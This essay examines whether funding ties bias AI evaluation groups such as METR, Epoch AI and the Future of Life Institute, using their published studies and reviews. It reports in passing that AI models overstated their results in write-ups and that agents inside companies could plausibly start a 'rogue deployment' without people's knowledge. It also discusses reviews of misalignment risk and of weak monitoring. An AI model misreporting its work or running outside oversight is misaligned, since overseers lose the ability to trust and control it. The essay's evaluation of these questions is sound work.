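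Hagendorff and Meding found that industry papers discussed social impact no less than academic ones did. This is weak evidence against the idea that company money keeps researchers from discussing it. But they compared the papers by searching for particular words, and a paper can mention fairness in one sentence without discussing it further.

On the accelerationist side, Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so readers should discount its essays against regulation in the same way. Companies use this reasoning themselves when it helps them. Google once questioned the Campaign for Accountability's work because Oracle, a Google rival, funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that the same doubt should apply to academics whom technology companies fund.

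Tobacco research offers an example of a critic with a stake. *Warning*, an essay by a researcher whose work had some tobacco funding, accuses anti-tobacco organisations of attaching conditions to grants that all but dictate the conclusions. The author has an obvious reason to say so. But the essay also claims that studies without industry money had produced similar results to those of a colleague with industry grants. Readers can check that claim by looking up the studies, whatever the author's motives.

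## How published findings compare with the predictions

Medical researchers have measured how much more often a drug looks good when its maker pays for the trial. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for AI. It would be hard to produce because few groups run the relevant tests, and many of them share donors, staff or access to the same companies' models.

Without such a figure, the evidence comes from a handful of well-known cases, mostly from METR and Epoch AI. These cases can show whether a group with ties to the donors will publish an unwelcome result, but not how often it does so or how far the field as a whole favors one side.

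### Nineteen per cent slower

In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. This let METR compare each programmer's work with and without AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

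The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20 per cent. In fact the jobs took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). The study had so few programmers that the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent.

If either charge were true, we would expect few results like this from groups tied to safety donors. The result fits the AI-ethics charge especially poorly, because the disappointing tools ran mostly on Anthropic's models. METR's fundraising page, *Why donate?*, still lists the finding among the group's main achievements, which would be a strange choice if METR thought its donors wanted only frightening or flattering news about AI.

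A follow-up published in February 2026 suggested that AI saved programmers time instead. METR had started this second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Those who returned from the first study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

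METR did not trust these numbers either. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had left some tasks out because they did not want to do them without AI, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse. METR concluded that the real time saving was probably larger than it had measured and began changing the design.

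When METR published the first result, it described the finding as a snapshot of early-2025 tools, and the tools did improve. Together, the two studies look like the work of an honest group reporting on changing tools, though either charge could also explain why a group would announce that AI had started to help programmers. The slowdown finding is now too old to be much evidence about current AI, so it is useful here as evidence about METR.

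### Training methods and laboratory novices

Epoch AI reported a more recent shortfall in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one recently devised by human researchers, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

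These results fit poorly with the AI-ethics charge, since both models fell short and Anthropic's fell further. An accelerationist might reply that Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results, and that such findings alarm people. Even so, a test that the models passed would have been more useful to anyone who wanted to scare Congress about self-improving AI.

Epoch AI depends on safety donors more clearly than METR does. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, totalling $47.8 million, or about 96 per cent of the value of all donations with a stated amount. Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in two grants in 2026. The latest and largest Coefficient Giving grant came in the same month as the test, but the funder had presumably settled on it before the results came out,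 so the timing proves little.

Epoch AI also has reasons to want AI companies to do well. It has done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, plus a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, and says it seeks full editorial independence when it takes on such work. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. A disappointing result about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models went against both those interests and what critics say its donors want.

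The laboratory trial concerned one of the donors' main fears, that chatbots will help amateurs make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while doing the kinds of laboratory task involved in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

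With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In that group, 69 per cent managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have far surpassed.

Both charges imply that safety donors would not want a reassuring result about biological weapons. But the trial's connection to safety philanthropy is unclear, so it is better evidence about the danger than about the donors. If AI companies turned out to have paid for it, critics could reasonably say that a null result suited the companies because it spares them expensive safeguards.

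### What a time horizon measures

METR's most influential work suggests that AI is advancing very fast. It measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do, meaning the time a skilled person needs to do them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate this time for each task, have the model attempt the tasks, and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from task length.

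The curve is logistic, which means that the chance falls smoothly from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones. For a task that takes a person time *t*, it can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

where *a* reflects the model's general ability and *b* how quickly it struggles as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the chance is one half. That happens when a = b log₂ t, so the horizon is 2^(a/b).

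A model with a horizon of 27 hours therefore fails half the time on tasks of that length, and it may finish one in an hour rather than working for 27. The figure is much shorter for someone who needs more reliability. If *b* were 0.6, for example, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long, or between five and six hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's original study found a doubling time of about seven months, which would mean about threefold growth in a year rather than tenfold.

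METR needed the harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

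An outside statistician has found a flaw in the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but not the recent progress, because longer tasks do get steadily harder for AI.

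*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. Safety donors did not pay for the companies' measurements, though the comparison is rough. At 80 per cent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Both charges imply that donor-funded research would lean in that direction. But Naam was testing other people's extrapolations from METR's chart, and everyday work inside a company is messier than a benchmark with a clear answer. The gap probably comes more from the choice of tasks than from who paid for the measurements. The more modest figures came from two AI companies, which doesn't fit well with the idea that such companies exaggerate whenever they can.

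### One figure for senators and investors

The doubling time is almost equally consistent with both charges. If an AI has a 50% chance of finishing a job that takes a skilled person more than three working days, that is a reason both to inspect it before release and to buy it.

A bigger claim served both to promote the AI industry and to argue for restricting it. On 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its main conclusion, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that time was running out,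 and suggested "stop the labs" as one response.

That week, investors were reading Anthropic's filing for the share sale, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) points this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and thinks the company had already crossed the threshold. She used to work at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

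While Anthropic was looking for buyers for its shares, a nonprofit with links to the donors announced that the company's technology was speeding up its own development. The timing does not help to choose between the two charges. Someone who believes the AI-ethics charge might find it suspicious, but the filing already contained the claim, and an accelerationist could cite Mowshowitz's reaction as proof that such findings exist to create demand for restrictions.

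Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company using the assessment mainly as an advertisement might have kept more of that evidence in, although hinting at secrets that would be valuable to rivals can also be good advertising.

### A low risk and an inadequate report

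Findings about Anthropic's own conduct distinguish better between the two charges. On 20 October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do so much damage, so their conclusion is only weak support for Anthropic's safeguards.

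They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. They had read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would suppose.

If the AI-ethics charge is right, funded reviewers should rarely call Anthropic's safety work poor, but METR has done so repeatedly. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think the company's report adequately supported a February claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the August version in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic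 risk was low but said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low between February and August. By the time METR agreed with Anthropic in October, the company had already moved towards its critics, which makes the agreement look less like a favour.

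METR published its doubts about the monitoring and explained why it still agreed with the "low risk" conclusion. A group that wanted to protect Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion more gently, by keeping those doubts private or saying less about its reasons. A sceptic could still say that most people will remember only "low risk", a phrase that would reassure a customer or minister and that Anthropic could quote.

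The accelerationist charge fits the findings better here, since it predicts harsh reviews of every frontier company. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Someone who wanted tighter rules would welcome that conclusion, but careful investigators would also report it if it were true. METR also agreed that the current risk is low, which fits the accelerationist charge less well.

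### Who pays METR and who lets it in

The usefulness of these reviews depends on METR's independence, which critics dispute. Bass claims that the group has too much at stake to let Anthropic fail. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a more careful case. It was written after Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators such as METR's to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

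METR's first large funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million. METR's other named donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, none of which is part of effective altruism. METR also lists Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which have roots in that movement. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

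METR was previously open to limited donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers. It now bans gifts from frontier company employees, or at their direction, which closes the most obvious route for Anthropic's new wealth to reach it. A former employee could presumably still give, and so could a fund to which current employees had contributed without naming a recipient. METR also thanks individual donors from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024. Their gifts may be partly due to Anthropic's success, but the same may be true by now of many gifts from wealthy people in finance.

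Gyges points out that METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy funded, and says that several prominent METR staff once held prominent jobs at Open Philanthropy. He also reports that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for. He suspects that everyone involved knew where the money would end up, but admits that he cannot prove it.

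If Gyges is right about the $10 million, METR indirectly received more than half as much from Coefficient Giving as it got from the Audacious Project. The money could have gone through RAND for an innocent reason, since the Audacious Project had backed METR and RAND as partners in 2024 and the two already worked together. METR would still be closer to Coefficient Giving than its public list of supporters suggests, because the list does not mention RAND. Publishing the amount of every large grant, as Epoch AI does, would settle the matter.

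AI companies give METR free access to their models in the form of tokens, the units they normally charge for. Gyges argues that the tokens are therefore worth money, and he thinks METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. The tokens cost the companies less than the list price, and an evaluator has to use the models to test them. But METR also uses the tokens for research other than evaluating the company that supplied them, and in that case they are much like an ordinary donation.

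The social ties are harder to assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some of those companies' employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. He suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. METR has a written policy on conflicts and promises to disclose any it cannot remove, which is more than several other safety groups have offered. However, the policy leaves METR to judge which friendships count as conflicts.

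Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that it cannot force Anthropic to do anything, because Anthropic can ask it to leave. He puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. Both points are right, and they make Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a poor one. They do not show that METR's published findings are biased, because a small group without legal powers can still write an accurate report, though it may miss a great deal.

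### Desks, vetoes and redactions

Anthropic controls what METR sees, and the terms have changed quickly. For the October review, the company could veto publication or redact any of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they changed some wording in response to its comments but none of their conclusions. They worked only from the risk report and described their review as fairly lightweight.

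Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced new terms that would give METR's team access similar to an employee's. Six people received Anthropic equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company gave up its veto over what they publish. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

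Readers may have learned less from the assessment conducted under better terms. The review that Anthropic could have blocked was published in full, while the deeper assessment in November was published without most of its best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss, and METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But readers cannot check those conclusions without the evidence, so they have to trust METR more while its ties to Anthropic grow closer.

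Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR as an organisation holds no shares in Anthropic. Its operational independence is debatable, since it relies on Anthropic for models, documents, equipment and now desks. Any evaluator with deep access would face the same problem unless the law guaranteed that access.

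Anthropic has tried a less independent alternative. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay the consulting firm Accenture to test its models, and that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic conceded in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better. By comparison, METR's reliance on donations looks like a strength, even if some of those donations come from people with Anthropic shares.

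The order of events also counts against the idea that Anthropic rewards only gentle reviewers. Early in 2026, METR criticised the company's reasoning about automated research, and that autumn Anthropic offered it much deeper access. Perhaps Anthropic valued the credibility that a critic brings. METR may also become gentler once it has more to lose. The reviews it writes over the next year or two will be a better test of that than anything it wrote before it had this access.

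### The institute's report card

The result that best fits the AI-ethics charge comes from the Future of Life Institute, which asks outside experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai each got a D, and Alibaba, also Chinese, got a D−. Anthropic had the highest overall score, as it had in both earlier editions.

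Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, helped found the institute that ranks the company first. If the AI-ethics charge is right, groups with such ties will often rate Anthropic above its rivals.

A C+ is weak advertising, though, and no company earned more than a D for its preparations to keep superhuman AI under control, the institute's main concern. The low marks better fit the accelerationist charge that AI safety philanthropy aims to restrict the industry. So does the institute's call for a pause, which would have restrained Anthropic too.

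Tallinn's ties do not show that he influenced the grades. A panel of experts assigns them, and much of the institute's money came from Buterin's gift. A subtler bias could come from the choice of questions. An index that gives credit for published safety policies will favour Anthropic, whose founders share many of the institute's assumptions about what a careful company should do. Graders who work in AI ethics might give more weight to the treatment of workers who label data, the use of copyrighted books and harm to people whom AI systems misidentify. Nobody can tell from the institute's index whether Anthropic would still come first.

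### Results that nobody sees

The studies in which AI fell short became famous partly because they were surprising. A trial in which programmers worked 19 per cent faster with AI would have attracted much less attention, and might never have entered a debate about donors. Someone who judged METR by its most surprising studies would therefore overestimate how often it publishes disappointing results, while a critic who looked only at the Frontier Risk Report would underestimate it.

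Several of the cases also come from one unusually frank organisation, METR, which produced the slowdown trial, the time horizons and all the reviews of Anthropic. They are strong evidence about METR but much weaker evidence about the hundreds of other groups that safety donors support. Some of those groups may be more timid, since a small nonprofit hoping for its first grant from Coefficient Giving has less freedom to annoy people than METR, which has many donors.

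Leaving out unpublished work could bias the comparison in either direction. METR says it may skip some models because it has limited capacity, and readers cannot tell whether those models would have looked weaker. Epoch AI prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions, such as advising governments on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's redactions may hide evidence that AI is advancing faster than METR could show, or evidence that would have weakened METR's conclusions. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

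Companies also decide which evaluators to invite, so a reviewer whom Anthropic turned away would leave no report to count. A public register could help by listing each evaluation when the company and reviewer agree to it, naming everyone who paid, and later recording whether a report appeared and how much of it the company removed.
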